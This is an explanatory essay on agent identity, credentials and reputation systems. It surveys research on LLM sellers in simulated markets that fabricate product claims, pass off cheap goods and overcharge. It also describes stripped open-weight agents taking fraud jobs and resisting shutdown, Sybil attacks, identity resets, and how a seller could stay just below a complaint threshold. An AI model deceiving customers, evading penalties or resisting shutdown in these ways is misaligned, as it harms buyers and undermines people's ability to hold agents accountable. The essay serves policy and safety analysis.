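# Agent identity and reputation systems as a way to reward trustworthy AI agents

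## What the proposal is and what it would have to achieve

Agent identity and reputation systems give AI agents identifiers, credentials and records of past conduct, so that people, companies and other agents can decide which agents to trust. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying, selling or running software, for a person or organisation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots because an agent deals directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking website, and not only with its user. The paper also notes that agents are not legal entities. Nobody can sue or fine an agent, so any penalty has to reach its operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and collects what it earns.

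Supporters hope these systems will create incentives as well as provide information. If customers and websites choose agents that hold certificates for good properties, developers and users gain a reason to build and use such agents. Chan and colleagues call this incentive "races to the top" and compare it to web browsers flagging sites that lack a secure connection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to agents, applies similar reasoning to track records. It treats a good reputation as an asset because a damaged one limits what an agent can earn later. Less trusted agents would work under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while agents with a strong record would have few restrictions.

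Identity and reputation systems would reward agents for good behaviour, and that reward has to compete with the rewards for bad behaviour. This is hardest when an operator can take a capable model, remove whatever makes it refuse or object, and put it to work.

### Open-weight models and stripped agents

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Anyone who has the parameters can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open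 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already produced thousands of modified text models by training existing ones further to remove their safeguards.

Casper and colleagues give an example of the difference this makes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because copies were already on other people's machines.

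A stripped agent is an agent built on an open-weight model whose trained safeguards have been removed. The operator need not be the person who removed them, since one modified copy can be shared with any number of users. Running the largest models still takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable ones to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

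Most uses of open-weight models don't involve stripped agents. Researchers need access to the parameters, hospitals and firms want to keep sensitive data on site, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. A market that refused every agent running on an open-weight model would turn away a lot of honest business along with the stripped agents.

### Two agents selling the same service

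Suppose two agents sell data cleaning to small businesses. A customer uploads a spreadsheet of its clients, and the agent merges duplicates, corrects misspelt addresses, fills gaps where it can find a reliable source, and returns the file for a fixed fee. Both agents run on the same open-weight model, so they are equally capable. The first follows the rules. It reports truthfully what it did, declines unlawful jobs and checks its work. The second is a stripped agent, and its operator lets it do whatever makes money.

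The edge is the extra profit the second operator makes by running a stripped agent instead of a rule-following one. It has four sources, and a bad reputation affects some of them much more than others.

The stripped agent can win sales by deceiving customers. It advertises that it verifies every address against official records, verifies none, and fills the empty telephone column with invented numbers. Buyers in the simulated marketplace of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, prefer listings that claim more desirable attributes, so invented claims make a listing more attractive in the short run. Reputation can touch this source, because the people who lose are the customers, and customers leave reviews. But some of them will never ring the invented numbers. Yang and colleagues build this problem into their model: the platform sees a rate of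 complaints, in which deceived buyers mix with satisfied ones who complained by mistake, and it never sees the truth about the product. (Intact safeguards are no guarantee of honesty either. In the same experiments merchants under instructions to be honest still made things up. "Rule-following" therefore describes what an agent does, whatever model it runs on.)

The agent stripped of its rules can also earn money from jobs that other agents refuse. For example, a man might want a stolen client list tidied up for a fraud campaign. The rule-following agent declines, and the stripped agent takes the job, perhaps at a higher price. The man gets what he paid for and leaves a five-star rating. Customer feedback does not reduce this income and may increase it, since a reputation for asking no questions attracts people with something to hide. Only reports from outside the deal, such as from the people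 on the stolen list or the police, could damage the agent's record.

The stripped agent's operator also saves money by not screening customers, double-checking output, asking a human to approve doubtful steps or deleting the data afterwards. How much reputation discourages these omissions depends on who notices them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes monitoring an agent's results from monitoring the process that produced them, and a customer's rating usually judges the results. A customer would give a bad rating to an agent that returned a file with scrambled columns, but a good one to an agent that returned a clean file and left a copy on an unprotected server. An operator could skip many of these checks without removing the model's safeguards, so only part of the saving is due to stripping.

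Finally, the stripped agent is hard to shut down. Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using copies of a model that they already have. A host can still switch off a particular machine. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that could pay for their own upkeep, identifies the host and any account that requires proof of identity as choke points. Even a well-funded agent stops when it loses them, and it escapes only if it can start new copies faster than others take the old ones down. The data-cleaning operator gains even from a delay, because each week that the agent survives after someone has tried to stop it brings in another week of fees. A bad reputation can't turn off a machine, but it drives customers away, and an agent without customers earns nothing by staying online.

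Of the four, the refused jobs are the hardest for a reputation system to deter, because the buyer and seller are both satisfied. To deter that trade, someone has to know who the operator is or control something the operator needs, such as payment services or computing power, and be able to withhold it.

### Identity, credential and reputation

Identity, credentials and reputation serve different purposes, and an agent can have any one of them without the other two. Proposals in this field often treat them as one package.

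Identity concerns who is answerable for an agent. Chan and colleagues (2025) describe identity binding as establishing who a person or company is, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Licence plates do this for cars. A trusted intermediary could keep the name from the public and release it when someone has a legal claim. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, defines an agent ID as an identifier for one running instance of an AI system, together with information about it such as its certificates and past incidents. With an agent ID, a customer of the data-cleaning agent could learn that it is the same agent as last week, but would not know whom to sue unless the ID also led to a legally accountable person or firm.

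A credential is a signed statement about an agent or its operator that a counterparty (whoever deals with the agent) can check. An auditor might certify, for example, that the data-cleaning agent deletes every file after the job. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An operator can also obtain the certificate for one model and run another. In the example, the second operator could submit the intact model for certification, then run the stripped version while still displaying the certificate. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this swap as a separate threat from false identities and from owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did.

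*Intelligent AI Delegation* defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. It distinguishes this from trust, the private threshold each customer sets for a particular task. A hospital may therefore reasonably refuse an agent with an excellent record of cleaning mailing lists. Even an accurate history can mislead, because an agent can raise its score by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs.

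Identity and reputation are distinct, since a registered company can run a dishonest agent and an anonymous agent can have years of honest work behind it. The most important connection between them here is that reputation depends on identity. A record gives an operator a reason to behave well only if the operator can't forge it or abandon it.

### Sybil attacks and identity reset

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to distort a reputation system, usually to forge a record. The operator of the stripped agent registers forty more agents. Each of them hires the stripped agent to clean a trivial file, pays a fee that goes back to the operator, and posts a glowing review. A real customer who looks up the agent finds forty-one reviews and can easily miss the one honest complaint.

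*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works through nearly the same case. It proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that the reputation system can disregard endorsements that all lead back to one source. To detect the scheme, the system has to check whether the forty reviewers share an owner, since each one, inspected alone, may have a valid registration.

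Agents make this kind of fraud cheap. Otsuka and colleagues observe that human collusion requires willing participants, whereas a Sybil attack with agents requires only computing power. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that tests for whether a user is a unique human do not work for agents, because they rely on bodies or social ties, and an operator can copy an agent at almost no extra cost. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a blockchain registry for agents, and found that a single feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation, at a cost of less than one US cent on two of the three blockchains it examined.

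In an identity reset, an operator abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Suppose an agent works honestly for six months and earns a good rating. It then accepts a week of large prepaid orders, delivers worthless work and disappears. The next morning, the same software starts taking orders under another name.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) analyse cheating as the liquidation of an asset. A good reputation brings future business, and the operator can keep it or cash it in at any moment. An operator that cheats and then returns under a new registration must pay the fee and also win customers again without a track record. The prospect of rebuilding gives the operator a strong reason to stay honest if it would take a year, but only a weak one if it would take an afternoon.

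Some authors use "Sybil attack" for both tricks. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), for example, describes an attacker who creates many identities either to gain influence or to escape punishment. Separate terms are useful because the defences differ. A filter that discards reviews from linked accounts removes the false praise, but it doesn't stop an operator from abandoning an identity to escape punishment. A probation period for newcomers discourages this, because the operator has to go through probation again with each new identity. False praise can weaken that defence too, since an operator who can manufacture forty good reviews can get a fresh identity through probation quickly.

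Identity binding counters both if it links the agent to someone who would suffer from being found out. Gatta and colleagues describe markets that require verified payment details or business documents, where misconduct can lead to exclusion or legal liability, or make it costly to return. However, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people's safety and hinder whistleblowers, and they conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents.

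### Four questions for every system

Whether a given system pays agents for being trustworthy, or only for holding a credential, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What does the system observe? Its evidence may be identity documents, customer ratings, payment records or the software that is running. A system that observes only ratings will miss the job done for the man with the stolen list.

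2. Who can obtain its credential? If the operator of the stripped agent can get it as easily as the honest operator can, it separates nobody from anybody. Website certification offers a warning. Chan and colleagues recall the privacy seals of the company TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Strict requirements can fail in the opposite way. They exclude honest operators who lack the staff and money to comply, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that they therefore select for organisational capacity and not for trustworthiness.

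3. What access does the credential give? It may open a bank's payment service or merely decorate a profile page. For limited trials, Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services could slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in, which is a mild reward. The quantity to look for is the gated share: the share of available business that is open only to agents with an accepted credential.

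4. What does misconduct cost the operator? The loss may be a name that took an hour to register, a deposit, or the right to trade at all. What counts is the loss after the operator has tried an identity reset.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Suppose every large buyer of data cleaning began to require a certificate, raising the gated share to nine-tenths of the market. If the stripped agent could not get the certificate, its operator could sell only to the remaining tenth and would have to weigh the edge against the lost business. If any operator could buy the certificate for a small fee, the stripped agent's operator would buy one too, keep the whole edge, and be able to show customers the auditor's name.

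## What dishonest agents gain in simulated markets, and what a reputation penalty takes back

In a simulated market, language models play the sellers and usually the buyers too. Because the researchers know the truth about every product, they can count lies that a real platform would never notice. They can also add a reputation system while leaving everything else the same, which lets them directly compare what sellers earn by lying with what a bad reputation costs them. The markets are crude, since most last fewer than twenty rounds and nobody loses real money.

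### What a false claim earns

Yang and colleagues built their marketplace from real catalogues, with 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant is a language model that sells one brand's goods. In every round, it sees its rivals' listings and some of a product's true attributes, such as its material or certifications, and then writes its own listing. The researchers withhold the other true attributes. The merchant can leave them out, guess one correctly, or invent a claim. The fabrication rate is the share of the claims a merchant adds that appear nowhere in the product's full record.

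Yang and colleagues instructed merchants to include only attributes that the product actually had. Under competitive pressure, the fabrication rate was still 63–80%, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. They then tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict order and a checklist. The only one that helped much was a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a lower reputation. It lowered the fabrication rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the rate stayed at 81% and 72% for the two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

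These merchants had conflicting instructions. Besides the honesty rule, they received one of two versions of competitive pressure. One said their only objective was to beat competitors, and the other said to "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily read as permission to disregard the honesty rule. The figures therefore describe what happens when an operator adds an honesty rule to otherwise ruthless instructions, and they would probably be lower under neutral ones. Fabrication also rose sharply when many sellers offered the same product, whereas merchants with a distinctive product invented almost nothing.

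Yang and colleagues found that false product claims attracted model buyers. They showed the buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with false features added. With a single false feature, Gemma chose the dishonest listing 80% of the time, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose it at least 95% of the time, and Llama chose it almost always. The buyers had no way to check the claims, so it was reasonable for them to prefer the product that seemed to offer more.

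The merchants all ran on ordinary models with their safeguards in place, and an operator who wants false listings apparently needs only to prompt the model forcefully. Removing the safeguards therefore adds less to the income from false advertising than it first appears, because an operator can collect much of that income with them in place.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. An honest seller earns $4 on each high-quality unit and $1 on each low-quality one. A seller who passes off a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns $6. The seller's limited budget widens the gap, because low-quality units cost less to make. With $18 a round, a seller can make four high-quality units and earn $16, or make nine low-quality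 units, sell them as high-quality, and earn $54. Each deceived buyer pays $8 for something worth $4.

With only customer ratings to restrain them, sellers running on GPT-4o made about 46 fake sales in an average run of 357 transactions, or 13%. The buyers had enough money to purchase everything on offer, and they did, so bad ratings never lost anyone a sale and can't explain why the other 87% of transactions were honest. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated in every round. GPT-4o passed up most of that profit, perhaps out of honesty or perhaps because it failed to calculate that cheating would earn more.

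### Training a model to sell

Besides giving a model a pushy prompt, an operator can train it on its sales results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different personality, chose the pitch they preferred, and the training reinforced the majority's choice. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the reasons customers gave for their choices.

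El and Zou report in their abstract a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but in their detailed results these two numbers come from different versions of Llama. Training on choices alone raised Llama's win rate against the untrained model by 6.3 percentage points and its rate of misrepresentation by 5.7%. Training on choices and reasons raised the win rate by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%. The misrepresentation increases are relative to a low starting rate, so the 14.0% rise took it from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after training on choices, but its sales hardly increased.

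Deception can't explain much of Llama's 5.9-point improvement. Training added about one misleading pitch in every 300. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 points. Almost all of the improvement came from persuasion that the judge, GPT-4o, did not classify as misrepresentation. Human readers also preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons.

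The false claims still matter because the prompts told the models to stay truthful. After training, one pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. An operator who trains on sales figures alone will get some extra lies as a by-product. Yang and colleagues probably found much higher rates because their buyers compared lists of attributes, so every invented attribute counted, whereas a written pitch can win on style.

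### A penalty that works from complaints

Yang and colleagues designed a reputation penalty, which they call CARP, for a platform that sees only complaints. Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, displayed as up to five stars, and a higher reputation brings more sales. After every round the reputation recovers part of the way towards 1 and then falls by the penalty P:

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

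D is the complaint rate, the share of buyers who complained in that round. τ (tau) is a threshold, and max(0, D − τ) is the amount by which D exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. In the main experiments, 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and the threshold was about 7.5%. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% therefore received no penalty, while a seller with a rate of 20% exceeded the threshold by about 12.5 percentage points.

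The constant c sets how severe the penalty is overall, and it is the one number that the platform chooses freely.

The remaining term, 1 + λr, increases the penalty for the same excess as reputation rises. λ (lambda) was about 3.6, so the multiplier runs from 1 for a seller with no reputation to 4.6 for a seller with five stars. The multiplier rises because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, and fewer of those it deceives will notice and complain. Suppose a set of false claims pushes complaints 9.2 points above the threshold when a newcomer makes them, but only 2 points above it when a five-star seller does. Multiplying the first excess by 1 and the second by 4.6 gives both sellers the same penalty. Without the multiplier, the five-star seller would receive a much smaller penalty for the same lie, even though it would do more damage because a trusted seller reaches more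 buyers.

Yang and colleagues assumed the factor of 4.6 rather than measuring it. A platform can't work it out from complaints because it doesn't know which buyers were deceived, so it would have to audit a sample of sales. Real buyers might also behave differently. Someone who paid extra for a five-star seller may be quicker to complain when the product disappoints, and in that case the steeper penalty would be too large.

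The threshold protects honest sellers. Under a simpler rule, P = cD, every complaint is penalised, so an honest seller loses a little reputation each round to mistaken complaints and regains a little through recovery. Its reputation settles where the two balance, at 1 − c × (rate of mistaken complaints) ÷ (rate of recovery). If 5% of satisfied buyers complain, the recovery rate is 20% and c is 1, a seller that has never lied settles at 0.75. If the platform doubles c to deter liars, that seller drops to 0.5. With the threshold, the platform can raise c without lowering the reputation of an honest seller whose complaints stay at the usual level.

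The experiments compared this penalty with several other rules, including three established methods for scoring sellers or detecting changes in data. The table shows the share of normal sales that a completely honest seller kept under each rule.

| Rule | How it treats complaints | Honest sales kept |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Complaints have no effect | 100% |
| CARP | Only complaints above the threshold count | 100% |
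| Moving average | Recent complaints count more than old ones | 96% |
| Beta reputation | Averages good and bad outcomes over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| CUSUM | Adds up complaints over time and penalises the seller when the total passes a limit | 96% |
| Flat penalty (c = 3) | Every complaint counts equally | 91% |
| CARP without the threshold | Every complaint counts, and more so for trusted sellers | 89% |

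A loss of 4% could be most of the profit for a business with thin margins, and it falls on the sellers that the system is supposed to reward. CARP had the best overall score with all four models, on a measure that combines the share of buyers misled and the share of honest sales lost.

Setting the threshold in a real market would be harder. A platform that doesn't know how many complaints are mistaken can estimate the number from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming they are honest. Yang and colleagues say this works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. They may not be in a crowded market where most added claims are false, and the platform could then count complaints about real lies as mistaken. Honest sellers with few customers could also be penalized wrongly. Two mistaken complaints among twenty customers make a rate of 10%, which is over the threshold.

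### Lower sales, same lies

A reputation penalty can protect buyers by taking sales away from a liar or by giving the liar a reason to stop. In these experiments, the penalty on its own took sales away from liars but gave them hardly any reason to stop.

Yang and colleagues gave some merchants a bland note suggesting that they review how they organised their listings, to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of being prompted to think. Among these merchants, those that faced the penalty could see their stars and sales falling, but they still invented about as much as those that faced no penalty.

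Merchants fabricated less when a more pointed note replaced the bland one. After a fall in score, the new note told the merchant that its reputation and sales had dropped, that whatever it had changed in its last listing was to blame, and that it should reverse the change. Fabrication was about 60 percentage points lower than among unpenalised merchants for the two open-weight models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones. In these runs, the note stayed in the merchant's memory. When it disappeared after one round, merchants went back to inventing claims as soon as their reputation recovered.

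Explaining the rule in advance was much less effective. Some merchants read in every round that false claims lead to complaints, lower reputation and fewer buyers. They often repeated this reasoning in their own notes, but about half of what they added was still false.

Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest. The pointed note never mentions honesty, and merchants that lost nothing by lying never received it. But the note also includes the cause of the lost sales and instructions for what to do, so some of the improvement may just be the merchant following a new instruction.

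A platform can penalize a merchant but can't normally write notes into another company's agent. The operator would have to add the note, and the operator of the dishonest data-cleaning agent would do so only if lying was no longer profitable. But that operator has months of sales figures and can try out different listings, so a model's failure to connect its lies with its losses over six rounds is weak evidence that the operator would fail too. If the penalty takes back more than the lies earn, the operator has a reason to change the prompt, even if the agent never understands why.

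### Staying just under the threshold

An operator who studies the figures may also discover that a few lies go unpunished. Yang and colleagues tested this by telling merchants that the platform overlooked a small number of complaints and instructing them to stay just below the limit, without saying what it was. The merchants far exceeded the limit. Between 47% and 77% of the claims they added were false, and their reputations collapsed.

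An agent that calculated perfectly would do better. It would invent just enough to keep its complaint rate at the threshold and so avoid every penalty. Under the standard settings, this strategy misleads 2.3% of buyers. The figure rises to 8.8% if only 30% of deceived buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common. The threshold therefore allows some lying, and it allows more as complaints become less informative.

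The merchants' failure to stay within the limit is the part of this result most likely to change with newer models. All four models come from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger one might find the limit by experiment. It would then escape punishment, but it would have to lie much less than the merchants that exceeded the limit.

The penalty stops working when deceived buyers rarely complain. If a seller deceives every customer but fewer than 7.5% of them complain, the complaint rate never reaches the threshold. The data-cleaning agent that invented telephone numbers could be in this position. The steeper penalty for trusted sellers doesn't help, because it multiplies the amount by which complaints exceed the threshold, which here is zero. A seller could even escape the penalty by becoming popular before it starts lying. If 30% of a newcomer's deceived customers complain, and trust reduces complaints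 by the factor of 4.6 that Yang and colleagues assume, only 6.5% of a five-star seller's deceived customers will complain. That seller could deceive every customer without losing a star.

### When the customer can't judge the work

Customers are sometimes unsure what a service involved even after the job is done. A car owner whose engine runs again may not know whether the mechanic replaced a part that was fine. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for them with GPT-5.1 as both seller and customer.

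Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the seller can tell which. A full treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a basic treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. If the full treatment sells for 7, an honest seller earns 1, and a seller who charges for the full treatment but provides the basic one earns 5. A customer with a small problem is cured and never learns of the overcharge, but a customer with a big problem pays 7 and still has the problem.

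Erlei and Meub ran markets for 16 rounds, some where customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds and some where they couldn't. Reputation made little difference. It often slightly reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment, but it increased unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on overall welfare. Fraud persisted throughout unless the researchers gave sellers a goal that included other people's outcomes. An operator who wants profit has no obvious reason to set such a goal.

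Two features of the design weakened the effect of reputation. Customers knew only their own history with a seller, so a seller could cheat one without alarming the others. Everyone also knew the market would end after round 16. A purely selfish seller has no reason to be honest in the last round. If customers expect this, they won't reward honesty in round 15, so the seller has no reason to be honest then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A public record in a market with no fixed end might do better. Still, human players in an earlier experiment with the same basic rules benefited more consistently from reputation than the models did.

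The model customers were also poor at noticing when a seller had a reason to cheat. When customers can verify which treatment they received, they can infer a lot about a seller's motives from its prices. If the full treatment sells for 7 and the basic one for 3, the seller earns 1 either way and gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. GPT-5.1 customers largely ignored these margins and chose low prices. A liability rule that obliged sellers to solve the customer's problem didn't depend on the customer's judgement, and it worked better even when buyer and seller met only once.

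### Good records that nobody rewards

Reputation can fail even when the record is public and accurate, because other agents may not act on it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, playing four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

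Each arrangement's score runs from 0, if everybody defects, to 1, if everybody cooperates. With no arrangement to encourage cooperation, the models averaged 0.07. When the same players met repeatedly, the score rose to 0.59. When players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's recent conduct, it reached only 0.32. Adding information about how the partner's earlier partners had behaved lowered the score to 0.23.

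Reputation can in theory support full cooperation in these games, but the models punished bad records without rewarding good ones. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. When reputation information was available, their written reasoning often focused on uncertainty about what the other player would do. Shorter histories led to more cooperation, possibly because the models handle long records badly.

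The design leaves out the main way that reputation benefits an agent in a real market. Players were paired at random and couldn't refuse a partner, so a good record could earn an agent kinder treatment from its next partner but couldn't bring in more customers. Tewolde and colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt that agents will treat a trustworthy stranger well of their own accord, but they don't test what happens when others can refuse to deal with an agent that has a bad record.

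*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) comes closer to that test. Its market starts with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each producing one of three goods and needing the other two. In any trade, an agent can take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. After 50 rounds, Ng and Shen began adding agents programmed to cheat every time, until these made up 16 of the market's 34 agents. The researchers measured the total benefit to an average honest agent over 200 rounds.

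A public reputation score appeared to lower honest agents' gains, which were 1,105 with the score and 1,209 when agents could only talk to each other and remember past trades. Gains rose to 1,352 when agents could see reputation scores and also cut links to bad partners and seek new ones. This fits the idea that a score becomes useful once someone can act on it by refusing access.

The evidence is thin, however, because Ng and Shen ran each market only once. The market with reputation scores was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats had arrived, so at least part of the gap had another cause. The score was also slow to reflect cheating. It started at 1 and moved a tenth of the way towards 0 each time an agent cheated, so an agent that cheated in its first five trades would still have a score of 0.59. Such a slow score added little information for the honest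 agents, who already kept their own records of who had cheated them.

### Making the lie unprofitable or impossible

The arrangements that did best in these simulations relied less on the seller's reputation. In Ng and Shen's market, the highest total, 1,556, came from using a neutral mediator. When both sides handed it a trade, the mediator carried out the exchange, so neither could cheat. In *CoopEval*, mediation scored 0.70, second only to binding contracts at 0.80. Contracts were disappointing in Ng and Shen's market, where agents often refused to sign them and breached about a fifth of those that came due.

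Lei and colleagues tested a deposit alongside ratings. A seller could guarantee that a listing was high quality by depositing $8. A buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to challenge it and would then receive the seller's deposit. A fake that had earned the seller $6 now lost $2 if challenged. If a buyer challenges a fake with probability p, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once more than a quarter of fakes are challenged.

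With the guarantee, fake sales fell from about 46 per run to 14, while total sales rose. Sellers' combined profit rose by about a third, and buyers' combined benefit nearly doubled. The guarantee was much less effective when the researchers added messages about a price war among sellers. Fakes then averaged 8.0 per run with the deposit and 9.8 without it. Sellers could also decline to offer a guarantee, and an unguaranteed fake still earned the full $6 because buyers in this market bought everything. A deposit therefore deters lying only if buyers avoid sellers who won't post one.

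A reputation penalty also works only if someone can establish the truth. Lei and colleagues assume that buyers see a product's real quality after purchase and that every justified challenge succeeds.

### Sellers who keep the same name

Yang and colleagues tested their penalty in a market where merchants could not reset their identities, a condition that a real platform could not count on. Each merchant keeps one identity for the five or six rounds of a run, so a merchant with a ruined reputation can only change its behavior or wait for its reputation to recover.

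Lei and colleagues asked their sellers about their plans before each move. In the market with ratings alone, every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. Similarly, a 2010 study of human sellers on eBay, which Lei and colleagues cite, found that negative feedback rose 44% before sellers left the site. In 63% of cases, the simulated sellers' answers also showed an intention to return under a new identity. However, GPT-4o cheated far less than its questionnaire answers suggested.

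In Ng and Shen's market, every agent's score starts at 1, the highest possible. If a platform treats newcomers this generously and lets anyone register, a seller whose reputation has fallen to one star can escape the penalty by registering under a new name and be back at five stars by the next round.

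## When a good reputation is worth keeping

In most markets, customers avoid sellers they have never heard of or pay them less, so an established reputation has value. Economists spent decades studying when a selfish seller would protect its reputation, and the question was applied to AI agents only later.

### The premium that makes honesty pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether customers could keep sellers honest without courts. They assumed that sellers care only about money, and that when one cheats, every buyer soon knows and never forgets. Even so, sellers cheat in an ordinary competitive market, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. An honest seller then earns nothing extra from future customers, so it has no reason to mind losing them.

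Honesty is profitable only if the price stays above cost, so that each future sale brings a profit the seller would lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler show that a price high enough to keep sellers honest exists unless a seller could expand its output enormously while cheating. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the extra output would have to be more than 20 times what an honest seller produces. A factory could hardly expand that much, but software could come closer, since an operator can run many copies of an agent and accept many prepaid orders before the first complaint arrives.

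Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium also repays sellers for what they spent on building a reputation. His formula for its size appears in the working paper behind the article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980):

p = c + r(c − c₀)

Here p is the price, c is the cost of good work, c₀ is the cost of the worst work a seller can pass off as good, and r is the interest rate for one period. A cheat earns p − c₀ once, while an honest seller earns p − c in every period. The formula gives the price at which cheating and honest selling are worth the same.

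Suppose a proper data-cleaning job costs the operator $10 and a sham one costs $2. If customers notice a sham after one period and the interest rate is 1%, a premium of 8 cents is enough to keep the operator honest. If they need ten periods to notice, the premium has to be about 84 cents. If they have only a one-in-twenty chance of noticing in each period, it has to be $1.60. Deterring shams that few customers would detect, such as invented telephone numbers that are rarely called, therefore takes a much larger premium than deterring ones everyone sees at once, such as scrambled columns.

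In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has to sell its first job for $2, the price of a sham, even if it does the work properly for $10. If newcomers could charge more, a cheat could enter, sell one sham job, leave and enter again. The honest newcomer loses $8 at the start and earns it back through the 8-cent premium, since 8 cents a period forever is worth $8 at an interest rate of 1%. A legal minimum quality standard that ruled out any job costing less than $6 to do would halve both the newcomer's loss and the premium, but customers who wanted a cheap, rough job could no longer buy one.

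### What newcomers pay when names are free

Klein and Leffler assumed that a seller caught cheating could not start again in the same industry under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) dropped that assumption because people on the internet could change their names with a few keystrokes.

In their model, players meet at random in every round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators gain 1 point each, and two cheaters gain nothing. If only one player cheats, that player gains 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can look up any name's history.

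When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. When players can freely change names, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. This could work in theory, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

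Friedman and Resnick found a more robust arrangement, in which newcomers always cooperate and established players sometimes cheat them. A player that has been through this doesn't want to repeat it, so it keeps its name and behaves well. If 10% of players are new in each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time.

The dues lower the group's total payoff, because a cheat gains less than its victim loses compared with honest trade. If α is the share of players who are new in each round, the group loses a fraction α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would give it. That is about 5% when a tenth of the players are new and 14% when a quarter are. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable while names are free. The loss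 would probably be larger in a market for AI agents, where operators can launch new ones all the time.

Real markets impose these dues in various ways. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. New sellers accepted lower prices. When strangers swapped collectible playing cards online, the person without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for one in return.

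An entry fee can replace the dues, and it wastes less because someone receives the money. However, it has to be large enough to deter the richest potential cheat, and a fee that large keeps out honest people with little money. A fee that a student with one useful agent couldn't afford might be a minor expense for a well-funded fraud operation.

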